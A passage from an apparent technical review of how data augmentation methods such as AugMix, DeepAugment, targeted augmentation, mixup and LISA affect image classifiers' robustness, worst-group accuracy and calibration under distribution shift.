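| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 54.2 | 31.2 | 59.1 | 56.3 |
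| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 51.7 | – | – | – |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 62.8 | 54.8 | – | – | 58.3 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 58.7 | 54.3 | – | – | 57.1 |

Augmentation helped most with renditions. The standard network had an error of only 7.9% on photographs of the same 200 classes, and the change of style raised that by 56 points. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on renditions by almost 11 points, the best result for renditions in the table, but the network still got more than half of them wrong.

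The gains on simulated blur carried over to real blur but were smaller. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on ImageNet-C's four blurs from 65% to 45%, and the error on real blurry photographs by 7 points. The methods rank in a similar order on both, so simulated corruptions seem more useful for choosing a method than for predicting how much it will help.

On the storefronts, the older camera and the earlier years hardly changed the standard network's error, which was already 27.2% on ordinary test images. Photographs from France doubled it. AugMix reduced the error on these by 1.3 points, while style transfer and DeepAugment increased it by more than 2. French shops differ from American ones in their architecture and signs, and none of these augmentations reproduces those differences. We would expect this result from Mintun and colleagues' finding about corruptions, that augmentation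 helps when it produces something close to the new data.

In the fashion study, AugMix raised the average score by 2.2 points on the shifted images and 2.8 on ordinary test images, so the network became more accurate in general but no less sensitive to the shifts. Random erasing, a close relative of cutout, was meant to help with heavily hidden clothing. It raised the score there from 41.2 to 42.6, while style transfer raised it to 43.2. Cutout's large advantage on black squares in the previous section is therefore a poor guide to how much erasing helps with partly hidden clothes. The study did not test mixup, CutMix or cutout itself.

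Measuring only the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy can also mislead. Adversarial training had the smallest gap on renditions, 43.5 points, because its error on ordinary photographs had risen to 25.1%. Its error on renditions was 68.6%, the highest in the comparison.

### Texture and shape

A common explanation for the gain on renditions is that networks trained on photographs rely too much on texture, which paintings and embroidery don't preserve. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) tested this with images whose texture and shape belong to different classes, which people tend to classify by shape. For an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

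To train a network out of this habit, they created Stylized ImageNet, the repainted photographs from the previous section. Repainting keeps the layout and the label, but the new texture is unrelated to the class, so a network has to rely on shape to classify the picture. When they trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on these images, it learned to recognise objects mainly by shape.

A network can quickly lose its preference for shape. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an image's shape rather than its texture, counting only decisions that match one or the other. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), a ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. After further training on ordinary ImageNet, it followed texture in about 80% of cases. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that finishing training on clean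 images often improves ordinary accuracy, but here it would probably undo the preference for shape that the augmentation was meant to create.

The results on ImageNet-R support the texture explanation to some extent. Style transfer has an advantage there because the test set includes paintings. DeepAugment uses no paintings and did slightly better, which suggests that disturbing the texture helps even when the new texture doesn't resemble the test pictures. However, disturbing texture doesn't reliably help. In Yoo and Yoon's experiments on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, DeepAugment was 15 points less accurate than ordinary training.

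### Mixup against a well-tuned baseline

Results in domain generalisation, which means learning from several domains to do well on an unseen one, are hard to compare because studies have used different datasets, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, which covers seven datasets and uses each domain in turn as the unseen one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method and unseen domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

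One of the nine methods is a form of mixup that blends images from different domains. It is compared with ERM, which is ordinary training on all the available domains pooled. Every method, including ERM, also used random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale, except on the two digit datasets. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding mixup to ordinary augmentation rather than the effect of augmenting unaltered images.

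| Accuracy on unseen domains (%) | What differs between domains | ERM | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | link between colour and label | 52.0 | 51.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | rotation of digits | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | source of the photographs | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| PACS | artistic style | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| Office-Home | style and setting | 67.5 | 69.0 |
| Terra Incognita | location of wildlife cameras | 47.2 | 48.9 |
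| DomainNet | artistic style | 41.2 | 39.6 |
| Average | | 67.0 | 67.1 |

Mixup's gains and losses almost cancel out. Neither mixup nor any other method beat ERM's average by more than a point, however the settings were chosen. ERM also beat all the earlier published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7%, against a previous best of 84.5%. They suspect that strong augmentation, a larger network and careful tuning all helped, but they didn't measure augmentation's contribution separately.

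Settings are hard to choose because there are no labelled images from the unseen domain to tune on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose them. The first holds back some images from every training domain and picks the settings that do best on those images. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the domains left out. The third, which they call an oracle, uses images from the test domain. It gives some idea of how much better the choice could be, but it uses data that should be unseen, so it isn't a valid way to compare methods.

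| Average accuracy (%) | Images from the training domains | Leaving out a training domain | Images from the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

CORAL and MMD train a network to produce similar internal features for every domain, while IRM trains it to produce features for which the same classifier is best in every domain. Mixup ranks second of the nine methods under the first way of choosing settings and fifth under the other two. IRM rises from eighth to second when settings are chosen on the test domain, mainly because its accuracy on Colored MNIST increases from 52% to 70%. Mixup falls behind ERM when a training domain is left out because of the same dataset. Without Colored MNIST, mixup would average 69.0% and ERM 68.7%.

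Some of mixup's results hold for all three ways of choosing the settings. It beats ERM on VLCS and Office-Home but loses to it on DomainNet. Office-Home and DomainNet both involve changes of style, so the kind of shift doesn't explain the difference.

A later comparison of mixup variants shows that an average gain can come from a single domain. In *Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization* (2022), mixup raised accuracy on Office-Home from 66.5% to 68.1%, with a gain on each of its four domains. On another dataset with four domains, it raised the average from 46.1% to 47.9%, but the whole gain came from one domain, where accuracy rose from 49.8% to 59.6%. Mixup made almost no difference on one of the other domains and lowered accuracy on the remaining two. ERM's result on the domain that improved had a margin of error of 4.4 points, so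 that gain may be partly luck.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as removing features. If the removed features are the ones whose link with the label differs between domains, accuracy on new domains should improve. They leave open how to find the right augmentation for a given problem.

### Choosing what to randomise

Targeted augmentation, Gao and colleagues' approach from the first section, deliberately randomises a domain's accidental features and keeps its informative ones. Generic augmentation, such as flipping, mostly varies features that differ from image to image within every domain. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that differs between domains, including the informative features.

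For linear regression, Gao and colleagues work out what each choice costs. Let $K$ be the extra error on new domains, compared with the best possible model, of a model that ignores every feature that varies between domains. Let $D$ be the number of training domains and $p$ the number of such features, accidental and informative together. If $D<p$ and there are unlimited examples from each training domain, the expected extra error without augmentation is at least

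$$K\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right).$$

Generic augmentation has the same lower bound, because it doesn't remove the chance correlations between accidental and informative features. Domain-invariant augmentation adds exactly $K$ to the error, however many domains there are, because the model can't use the informative features at all. With targeted augmentation, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log D/D$ once $D$ is large compared with the number of informative features.

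Suppose there are 5 informative features, 500 accidental ones and 200 training domains, and the features vary ten times as much between domains as within them. The extra error is then at least $0.60K$ without augmentation or with generic augmentation, and at most about $0.06K$ with targeted augmentation.

Unlimited data is a strong assumption. In simulations with only 5,000 examples in total, generic augmentation also reduced the error on new domains, because it made individual examples harder to memorise. Generic augmentation still did much worse than targeted augmentation unless there were around 1,000 domains or more.

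### Stain colour in tissue slides

Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from the first section, consists of small patches from tissue slides stained with haematoxylin and eosin. The task is to decide whether a patch contains a tumour. Stain colour correlates with the label in the three training hospitals, so a network can use colour as a shortcut, which fails at a hospital with different staining.

The hospitals also differ in how advanced their patients' breast cancer is. Most patients at two of them have an earlier stage, while nearly half of those at the third have a later one. The stage affects how the tumour tissue looks, and these differences help to identify tumours at any hospital. An augmentation that distorted the shapes of cells to make images from different hospitals look alike would destroy useful information.

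Stain colour jitter changes a patch's colours but not its label or the shapes of its cells. It expresses the patch in terms of the two dyes instead of red, green and blue, randomly varies the dye colours, and converts the result back to an ordinary picture. After a model has trained on enough variations, the shade of pink or purple is no longer a reliable way for it to predict the label.

Gao and colleagues compared this with generic augmentations. They made the same comparison on wildlife photographs, where the targeted method pastes each animal onto backgrounds from cameras that recorded its species. They gave each method ten tuning runs and chose the settings using hospitals or cameras that were in neither the training set nor the test set. The wildlife score is macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false identifications and counts every species equally.

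| | Tumours, new hospital: accuracy (%) | Wildlife, new cameras: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 65.2 | 30.2 |
| Mixup | 69.4 | 28.9 |
| CutMix | 60.9 | 28.4 |
| Cutout | – | 32.6 |
| RandAugment | 75.3 | 33.3 |
| Targeted augmentation | 90.5 | 36.5 |

On the tissue slides, the targeted augmentation, stain jitter, improved accuracy at unfamiliar hospitals by 25 points, compared with 10 for RandAugment, the best generic method. RandAugment may have done so well here because some of its edits change colours. Stain jitter also raised accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals, from 89.3% to 96.7%. The accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals shrank from 24 points to 6.

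CutMix did worse than no augmentation on both datasets. Gao and colleagues say mixup did too, and suggest that blending distorts the cells, but their figures for the tissue slides show mixup 4 points ahead of no augmentation. Results on the slides vary so much from run to run that even 20 runs are too few to be confident of a gain or a loss. On the wildlife photographs, mixup lowered the score, whereas DomainBed's version raised accuracy slightly on unseen wildlife cameras. These results show no sign of a dependable benefit from mixup when the cameras change.

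Both datasets belong to WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that arose in real data collection. The training setups largely follow WILDS and its 2021 extension. Gao and colleagues cite *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, DomainBed and *The Many Faces of Robustness* as evidence that generic augmentation helps on some datasets but not on others.

Keeping the informative features accounts for less than half of the gain. When Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, whether or not it had recorded the species, the score on new cameras was 34.7. Varying the background therefore accounts for 4.5 points of the improvement, and preserving the habitat for another 1.8. The pattern was similar for bird calls recorded by new microphones, where the score was 27.8 without augmentation, 33.7 when they mixed calls into recordings from any region, and 37.8 when the recordings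 came from the same region as the bird. Someone who doesn't know which background features matter could still get much of the benefit, at least on these datasets.

The practical drawback is that each problem needs its own method. Pasting animals requires an outline of every animal, and stain jitter requires knowledge of the dyes. Nobody has an equally simple method for French storefronts, because the accidental differences include the buildings themselves.

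### Augmentation or more varied pretraining data?

Pretraining on more images is the main alternative, and its results depend heavily on what those images contain. Basart and colleagues used ResNeXt-101, a larger network than ResNet-50, to compare the two augmentations with pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures labelled by their hashtags, roughly 1,000 times as much labelled data. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had trouble with them.

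| ResNeXt-101 | Renditions, error (%) | ImageNet-A, error (%) | ImageNet-C, mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.5 | 89.8 | 66.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 47.9 | 88.5 | 44.5 |
| Instagram pretraining | 24.2 | 54.6 | 51.7 |

Augmentation outperformed models pretrained on 1,000 times more data when the images were corrupted. Pretraining was far better on renditions and difficult photographs, and augmentation barely helped with the difficult photographs. The paper's summary states that augmentation outperformed pretraining but doesn't limit the claim to corruptions.

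Basart and colleagues point out that Instagram has many drawings and other artistic renditions, so ImageNet-R may not have been a shift for the pretrained network. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K (about 14 million images) gave a more controlled comparison. It lowered a ResNet-50's error on renditions by only 1.1 points, compared with 10.7 for the two augmentations, but it did better than any augmentation on the fashion images. Extra data seem to help with a shift when they include examples similar to the new inputs, which is also roughly when augmentation helps.

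Gao and colleagues tested whether targeted augmentation still helps after pretraining at a much larger scale. They fine-tuned CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, on the tissue slides and the wildlife photographs.

| | Tumours, new hospital: accuracy (%) | Wildlife, new cameras: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 65.2 | 30.2 |
| Smaller network, targeted augmentation | 90.5 | 36.5 |
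| CLIP | 96.0 | 43.5 |
| CLIP, targeted augmentation | 97.1 | 45.5 |

CLIP without augmentation beat the smaller networks with augmentation. CLIP is also a larger model with a different architecture, so its advantage can't be credited to pretraining alone. The smaller network for wildlife had been pretrained on ImageNet, while the one for tissue slides had no pretraining. Targeted augmentation still helped CLIP. On the slides it added 1.1 points, compared with 25 for the smaller network, but CLIP had few errors left and augmentation removed about a quarter of them.

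These comparisons date from 2020 and 2023, so they may underestimate what pretraining now achieves. In the 2025 LAION-C tests, even a web-trained model improved greatly after training on unfamiliar distortions, but those distortions were synthetic. A sensible default for new places and cameras is probably to start with a broadly pretrained model and add targeted augmentation if the accidental differences are known.

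### Editing images with generative models

An image generator could in principle make changes that are hard to program by hand, such as a different material or different lighting. It would also bring in knowledge from its own training data. *InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) uses one to edit parts of each training photograph. A simple detector finds the most eye-catching regions, and the generative model changes their texture, lighting or style. The method then discards any edited patch that a separate trained classifier no longer assigns to the original class. It applies further changes to the remaining patches, such as rotation and blending with fractal patterns, and blends them back into the same photograph. All the generative editing happens before training, so it adds little to the training time.

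Islam and colleagues report that InstructMixup beat nine other augmentation methods on seven datasets. The tests they list cover ordinary accuracy, corruption, occlusion, calibration and transfer to other tasks, but not new places, cameras or artistic styles. The gain on corruptions is only weak evidence that InstructMixup would help with these natural shifts, because DeepAugment greatly improved corruption results but increased the error on French storefronts.

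The classifier check guards against false labels, which Islam and colleagues consider a risk when a generator edits images unlike those it was trained on. However, it may also discard correct but unusual versions of an object because an existing classifier fails to recognise them. Some of these would be among the examples that would most help a network cope with a new style.

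## Does mixup break false associations, or does it only rebalance the data?

Unlike flipping photographs, mixup might stop a network from using the background as a shortcut, because it blends pictures with different backgrounds. Researchers often test this on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The team cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds.

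In the training set, 95% of each type of bird appears on the matching background. *Mind the GAP* lists the sizes of the four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. In the test set, half of each type appears on each background, so the background no longer helps to predict the type of bird.

With ordinary training (ERM), a ResNet-50's average accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in the training set, but its accuracy on the group it did worst on (worst-group accuracy) was only 60.0%. It still classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, presumably because it had memorised these exceptions instead of learning to ignore the background.

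### How LISA chooses its pairs

Plain mixup does little about the shortcut. If 95% of the pictures have a matching background, about 90% of random pairs consist of two such pictures. When mixup blends a waterbird on water with a landbird on land, the share of water in the picture equals the share of "waterbird" in the label, so the background predicts the blended label perfectly.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, propose choosing the pairs more carefully. Their method, LISA, treats each background as a domain and picks one of two rules at random for each mini-batch:

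- **Same class, different domains.** A gull on water blended with a gull on land keeps the label "waterbird", although the background is now part water and part land.
- **Same domain, different classes.** A gull on land blended with a sparrow on land always has a land background, but its label varies with the mixing weight. To match the label, the network has to look at the birds.

Yao and colleagues tested LISA on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In Colored MNIST, 80% of the training digits in each class share a colour. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, hair colour correlates with gender. In CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, toxicity correlates with the demographic groups they mention. For text, LISA can blend a language model's internal representations instead of the words.

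The table gives averages over three runs. Upweighting increases the loss on examples from rare groups. "Mixup within groups" blends only examples that share both class and domain.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 | 0.0 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Mixup | 56.2 | 3.1 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Mixup within groups | 68.0 | 24.0 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
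| Upweighting | 88.0 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Mixup and upweighting | 85.6 | 71.8 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 73.3 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

LISA beats everything else in the table on all four datasets, and plain mixup does worse than ERM on two. Yao and colleagues conclude that LISA works by cancelling the false association. But upweighting, which involves no blending, achieves 80 to 95% of LISA's improvement over ERM. On Waterbirds, LISA scores only 1.2 points higher than upweighting.

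Yao and colleagues also tested how well a simple classifier could guess the background from the network's output alone. It was right 95.0% of the time with ERM and 90.3% with LISA. If all the pictures in the dataset were pooled, an output that depended only on the type of bird would let the classifier guess correctly about 68% of the time. By this measure, LISA leaves most of the background information in place on Waterbirds. It removed much more of the colour information on Colored MNIST, where the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% with ERM to 58.4% with LISA.

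### What choosing pairs does to the training mix

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024) point out in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* that choosing which examples to pair also changes how often each kind appears in training. About 77% of the Waterbirds training pictures show landbirds, and the rest show waterbirds. If each picture must be paired with one from the other class, the first picture is a landbird 77% of the time and the second 23% of the time. Landbirds make up half of the paired pictures on average, so the pairing rule balances the classes before the pictures are blended.

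With more than two classes, the result is usually not perfectly balanced, but Teney and colleagues prove that it is at least as balanced as the original data. For example, if three classes make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, and each partner is equally likely to come from either of the other two classes, the new shares are 40%, 32.5% and 27.5%.

Balancing the classes alone does not break the link between class and background. The table shows each group's share under different pairing rules, calculated from the group sizes. Teney and colleagues measured nearly the same shares in their experiments.

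| Share of training examples (%) | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 73.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| Different class, any domain | 47.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Same class, different domain | 38.4 | 38.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Same domain, different class | 37.1 | 12.9 | 37.1 | 12.9 |

When the partner can come from any domain, the classes are equal but 95% of birds still have a matching background. Both of LISA's rules completely remove the link between bird type and background. The second also balances the classes, because each background has equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds. This requires using each of the 56 waterbirds on land as a partner about 62 times in one pass through the data.

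LISA's theoretical guarantee doesn't separate blending from rebalancing either. Yao and colleagues analyse a linear classifier on simplified data with two equally common classes and two equally common domains. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference between the classes within a domain, $\delta$ the average difference between the domains within a class, and $m$ the share of all examples in each of the two rare groups. The average difference between the classes over the whole training set is then

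$$\Delta+(1-4m)\,\delta.$$

The second term is the false cue. If each rare group makes up 2.5% of the data, this term equals $0.9\,\delta$, almost the full difference between the domains. When all four groups are the same size, $m=0.25$ and the term disappears without any blending. Yao and colleagues prove that, when the false association is strong and there is enough data, LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM and plain mixup. They do not compare LISA with training on the same pairs without blending them.

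### The same pairs without blending

Teney and colleagues ran that comparison. They chose pairs by the same rules but put the two examples into the mini-batch separately instead of mixing them, then dropped half of the batch at random to keep its size the same. Any difference from ERM must therefore come from the sampling. They trained each method nine times on five datasets where choosing pairs had previously improved results.

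On Waterbirds, plain mixup did worse than ERM. The best version of selective mixup, which blended examples of different classes from the same domain, did about as well as sampling all four groups equally often. The pairing rules also ranked in a similar order with and without blending. Teney and colleagues conclude that rebalancing explains the entire gain. Most of these experiments trained only a final linear layer on a fixed network, but training the whole network gave similar results.

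On CivilComments, the same pairing rule was the best form of selective mixup, but it did better without the blending. None of the many other combinations Teney and colleagues tried beat sampling every group equally.

**MIMIC-Readmission** contains hospital records used to predict whether a patient will return within 15 days. The larger class makes up 78.2% of the training data but only 66.5% of the later test data. Plain mixup and class balancing were each slightly better than ERM, and blending pairs from different classes was slightly better still. However, when Teney and colleagues combined plain mixup with class balancing, leaving out the blending made almost no difference. In that combination, the larger class made up 64.3% of the training examples, close to its share of the test data.

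The arXiv task is to assign each research paper title to one of 172 categories. Plain mixup clearly helped, and so did training on the selected pairs without blending them. Teney and colleagues found the two effects roughly additive. Blending lowered accuracy on titles from the training period but raised it on titles from later years, so here it did help with the shift.

Yearbook contains school portraits labelled male or female, with training pictures from 1930 to 1970 and test pictures from later decades. Plain mixup did slightly worse than ERM, but blending pictures of the same class did clearly better. Blending within a class doesn't change the class proportions, so rebalancing can't explain this gain. Combining these blends with equal sampling of the classes gave the best result.

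LISA's original experiments give more evidence that blending can help by itself. Mixup within groups doesn't change how often any group appears, yet it raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, by 4 points on Waterbirds and 13 on CivilComments. The rare examples are probably harder to memorise when they appear in a different blend each time. For shifts to new domains, Yao and colleagues blended examples of the same class regardless of domain, which again leaves the proportions unchanged. Accuracy rose from 32.3% to 35.5% on satellite images and from 29.9% to 31.9% on images from new experimental batches. These gains are much smaller than those from rebalancing on Waterbirds.

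Teney and colleagues attributed "much" of the improvement from selective mixup to rebalancing in their 2023 preprint, but "some" of it in the 2024 version. The more cautious wording fits the five datasets better.

Mixup's gain on CivilComments also depends on the ERM baseline. Yao and colleagues report that mixup raises worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 67.2%, whereas *Change is Hard* reports a rise from 63.2% to 66.1%. The two mixup results are close, so the gains differ mostly because the ERM baselines differ. *Change is Hard* also lists results for LISA, but they match mixup's on all ten measures, including the margins of error, so they are unlikely to come from an independent test of LISA.

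### When rebalancing makes things worse

Rebalancing helps if the test data are more balanced than the training data. Teney and colleagues found that this was true of all five datasets. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the balance comes from the scoring, because worst-group accuracy gives a rare group as much influence as a common one.

On Yearbook, pairing rules that brought the training data closer to the test data gave higher accuracy in seven of the nine test periods. The pattern reversed in the other two, as expected, because their classes were even less balanced than those in the training data.

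Teney and colleagues then swapped the training and test periods, so that the classes became less balanced at test time. The methods that had helped on the original dataset now reduced accuracy. Too much rebalancing can also hurt accuracy. On the research titles, sampling all 172 categories equally did very badly, because the test proportions were closer to the original ones than to equal ones. Sampling the time periods equally had a milder effect and worked much better.

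In practice, practitioners may not know in advance whether the classes will become more or less balanced. If unlabelled data from the new setting are available, the label-shift correction by Lipton and colleagues can estimate the new proportions. Otherwise, equal sampling is reasonable mainly when every group matters equally, whatever its size.

### Why upweighting can fail, and what reweighted mixup adds

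Upweighting also fails in some experiments. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, for large networks, discarding examples from the common groups reduces errors on rare groups but upweighting the rare groups does not. This is probably because the loss on a rare example is close to zero once the network has memorised it, so multiplying that loss by a large weight has little effect.

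The results of Sagawa and colleagues fit this explanation. Their method, group DRO, concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss. When they trained until the network fitted all the CelebA pictures, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both group DRO and ERM. When they stopped after one epoch, it was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% with ERM. Rebalancing therefore works much better if something stops the network from memorising the pictures.

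Han, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift*, use blending for this purpose. They give each example a weight $w$ and replace mixup's loss with

$$w_i\lambda\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}),y_i)+w_j(1-\lambda)\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}),y_j).$$

The network keeps seeing new blends, so it can't reduce the loss to zero by memorising a few rare pictures. With cross-entropy, the formula is equivalent to giving the whole blend a weight $\bar{w}=w_i\lambda+w_j(1-\lambda)$ and changing its label to

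$$\bar{y}=\frac{w_i\lambda}{\bar{w}}\,y_i+\frac{w_j(1-\lambda)}{\bar{w}}\,y_j.$$

Suppose mixup blends a common landbird picture of weight 1 equally with a rare waterbird picture of weight 3. The blend counts twice as much as one made from two common pictures, and its label is 75% waterbird, although the waterbird picture makes up only half of the blend.

When the groups are known, Han and colleagues set $w=\exp(C/\sqrt{n})$, where $n$ is the size of the example's group and $C$ is a setting to tune. This can favour small groups much less than weighting by inverse group size does. Inverse group size would give a waterbird on land 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, while this formula with $C=10$ gives it about 3 times the weight.

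When the groups are unknown, Han and colleagues first train an ordinary network and record how often it misclassifies each training example in the later epochs. They then give more weight to the examples it often gets wrong. This method needs no group labels, but mislabelled examples are also hard to fit, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that telling them apart from correctly labelled hard examples is usually infeasible.

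They report better results than earlier methods both with and without group labels. Because the method combines blending with rebalancing, its advantage over ERM doesn't show which of the two matters more.

### Later findings

Work since 2024 has mostly refined the case for rebalancing. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that repeating examples of a rare class can cause overfitting. As a compromise, it proposes discarding some examples of the common class and repeating those of the rare class less often. Of the options it compared on Waterbirds, keeping two common-class examples for each rare-class example worked best, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%.

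*DeconDTN-Toolkit* recommends resampling and reweighting for practical use because they are fast and need no tuning. However, in *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024), balancing the groups during pretraining on unlabelled images did not consistently improve the network's later worst-group accuracy.

*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) notes that resampling often performs nearly as well as mixup-based methods, but cites evidence that mixup improves the features a network learns. It also describes SelecMix, which blends examples that follow the false association with examples that contradict it. SelecMix improved accuracy on shifted data even when some labels were wrong.

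*Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) also found that combining images greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the improvement depended on limiting which images were used. When the selection included more images that were difficult for the original network, that network tended to focus on irrelevant parts of them, and the combined images received wrong labels.

LISA is also weak when the rare group itself changes between training and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested such shifts, for example by changing the mix of bird species in the rare groups of Waterbirds. On Colored MNIST, LISA's accuracy dropped substantially, while the paper's own method held up. Resampling or blending a few rare examples can't supply variation they lack.

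The same limit applies when the training data contain no exceptions. If every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, LISA would have no valid pairs to mix under either of its rules, and no resampling could break the link between bird and background. Someone would have to create the missing examples. For images, they could paste birds onto new backgrounds, as in targeted augmentation. For text, they could rewrite sentences so that the label changes but the misleading words stay.

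## Do these methods make a model better at knowing when it is unsure?

A classifier's mistakes on unfamiliar images do less harm if its confidence is also lower on those images, because a person can then check the doubtful cases. Confidence is the probability the classifier gives to its top class. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence should be correct.

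Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration for the methods they compared with AugMix. They sorted the $n$ test predictions by confidence, divided them into groups $B_1,\ldots,B_b$ of 100, and compared accuracy with average confidence in each group:

$$\text{RMS calibration error}=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{|B_i|}{n}\big(\text{accuracy}(B_i)-\text{confidence}(B_i)\big)^2}.$$

This root-mean-square (RMS) error does not measure accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses at random and assigns 10% confidence to every guess has an RMS error close to zero.

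### Why soft labels lower confidence

One-hot labels push a network towards probabilities near 1, so ordinary training tends to make networks overconfident. Overconfidence gets worse under distribution shift because accuracy usually falls more than confidence. Training with mixup's softer labels makes the network less confident, even on a clean photograph.

A network that is less confident on all images can be better calibrated on corrupted ones, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish them from ordinary images. Suppose a network is right about 95% of ordinary images and 76% of corrupted ones, roughly mixup's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C. If it is always 97% confident, its confidence is off by 2 points on ordinary images and 21 on corrupted ones. If it is always 85% confident, it is off by 10 points on ordinary images and 9 on corrupted ones.

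The results of Hendrycks and colleagues, averaged over four networks, fit this account:

| RMS calibration error (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| Cutout | 4.7 | 22.5 |
| Mixup | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| CutMix | 4.2 | 19.6 |
| AugMix | 3.6 | 8.5 |

Mixup more than doubled calibration error on ordinary images and halved it on corrupted ones. The direction of each change was the same for all four networks. Cutout, which keeps one-hot labels, had calibration error close to that of standard training.

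CutMix also blends labels, but it did not harm calibration on ordinary images. This may be because a pasted patch has sharp edges, so the network can recognise composites and be less confident only on them. A faint mixup overlay is harder to tell from a clean photograph. CutMix's improvement on corrupted images is less dependable, since it appeared on only three of the four networks, and the error on the fourth rose from 16.4% to 19.6%.

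AugMix was the best calibrated on both sets. It made far fewer mistakes on corrupted images, so its high confidence was more often justified. On ImageNet-C, its calibration error stayed nearly constant as the corruptions became more severe, even though its mistakes increased.

### Correcting confidence after training

Mixup does not always harm calibration on ordinary images. In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) found slightly better calibration with mixup than with standard training on CIFAR-10. They used weaker blending ($\alpha=0.3$) and the same weight decay for both methods, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used a lower weight decay for mixup. Pinto, Yang and colleagues also averaged the absolute gaps between accuracy and confidence instead of squaring them, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

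Pinto and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's raw outputs by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, without changing the predicted class. They chose $T$ using held-back images from the original distribution. CIFAR-10.1 in the table is a newer set of test photographs of the same ten classes, so it represents a natural shift.

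| Calibration error of a ResNet-50 (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.0 | 17.3 | 7.4 |
| Mixup | 2.9 | 11.4 | 4.1 |
| Standard training, temperature scaling | 1.5 | 12.3 | 4.4 |
| Mixup, temperature scaling | 2.2 | 10.8 | 5.7 |

Temperature scaling alone achieved more than four fifths of mixup's improvement over the standard network on corrupted images, and nearly all of it on CIFAR-10.1. With scaling applied to both networks, mixup was worse than standard training on CIFAR-10.1. For this network at least, someone who only wants better-calibrated confidence could get most of the benefit by fitting a single number, the temperature, after training.

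The chosen temperatures also show how far mixup lowers confidence. On CIFAR-10, the best $T$ was 1.3 to 1.5 for standard networks, which were overconfident, and 0.7 to 0.8 for mixup networks, which were underconfident. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the best $T$ for mixup was between 1.06 and 1.21, so mixup reduced overconfidence but did not remove it.

### Recognising images that belong to no known class

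OOD detection requires something different from calibration. A detector gives each image a score $s(x)$, such as the network's confidence, and treats images with low scores as unfamiliar. Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one:

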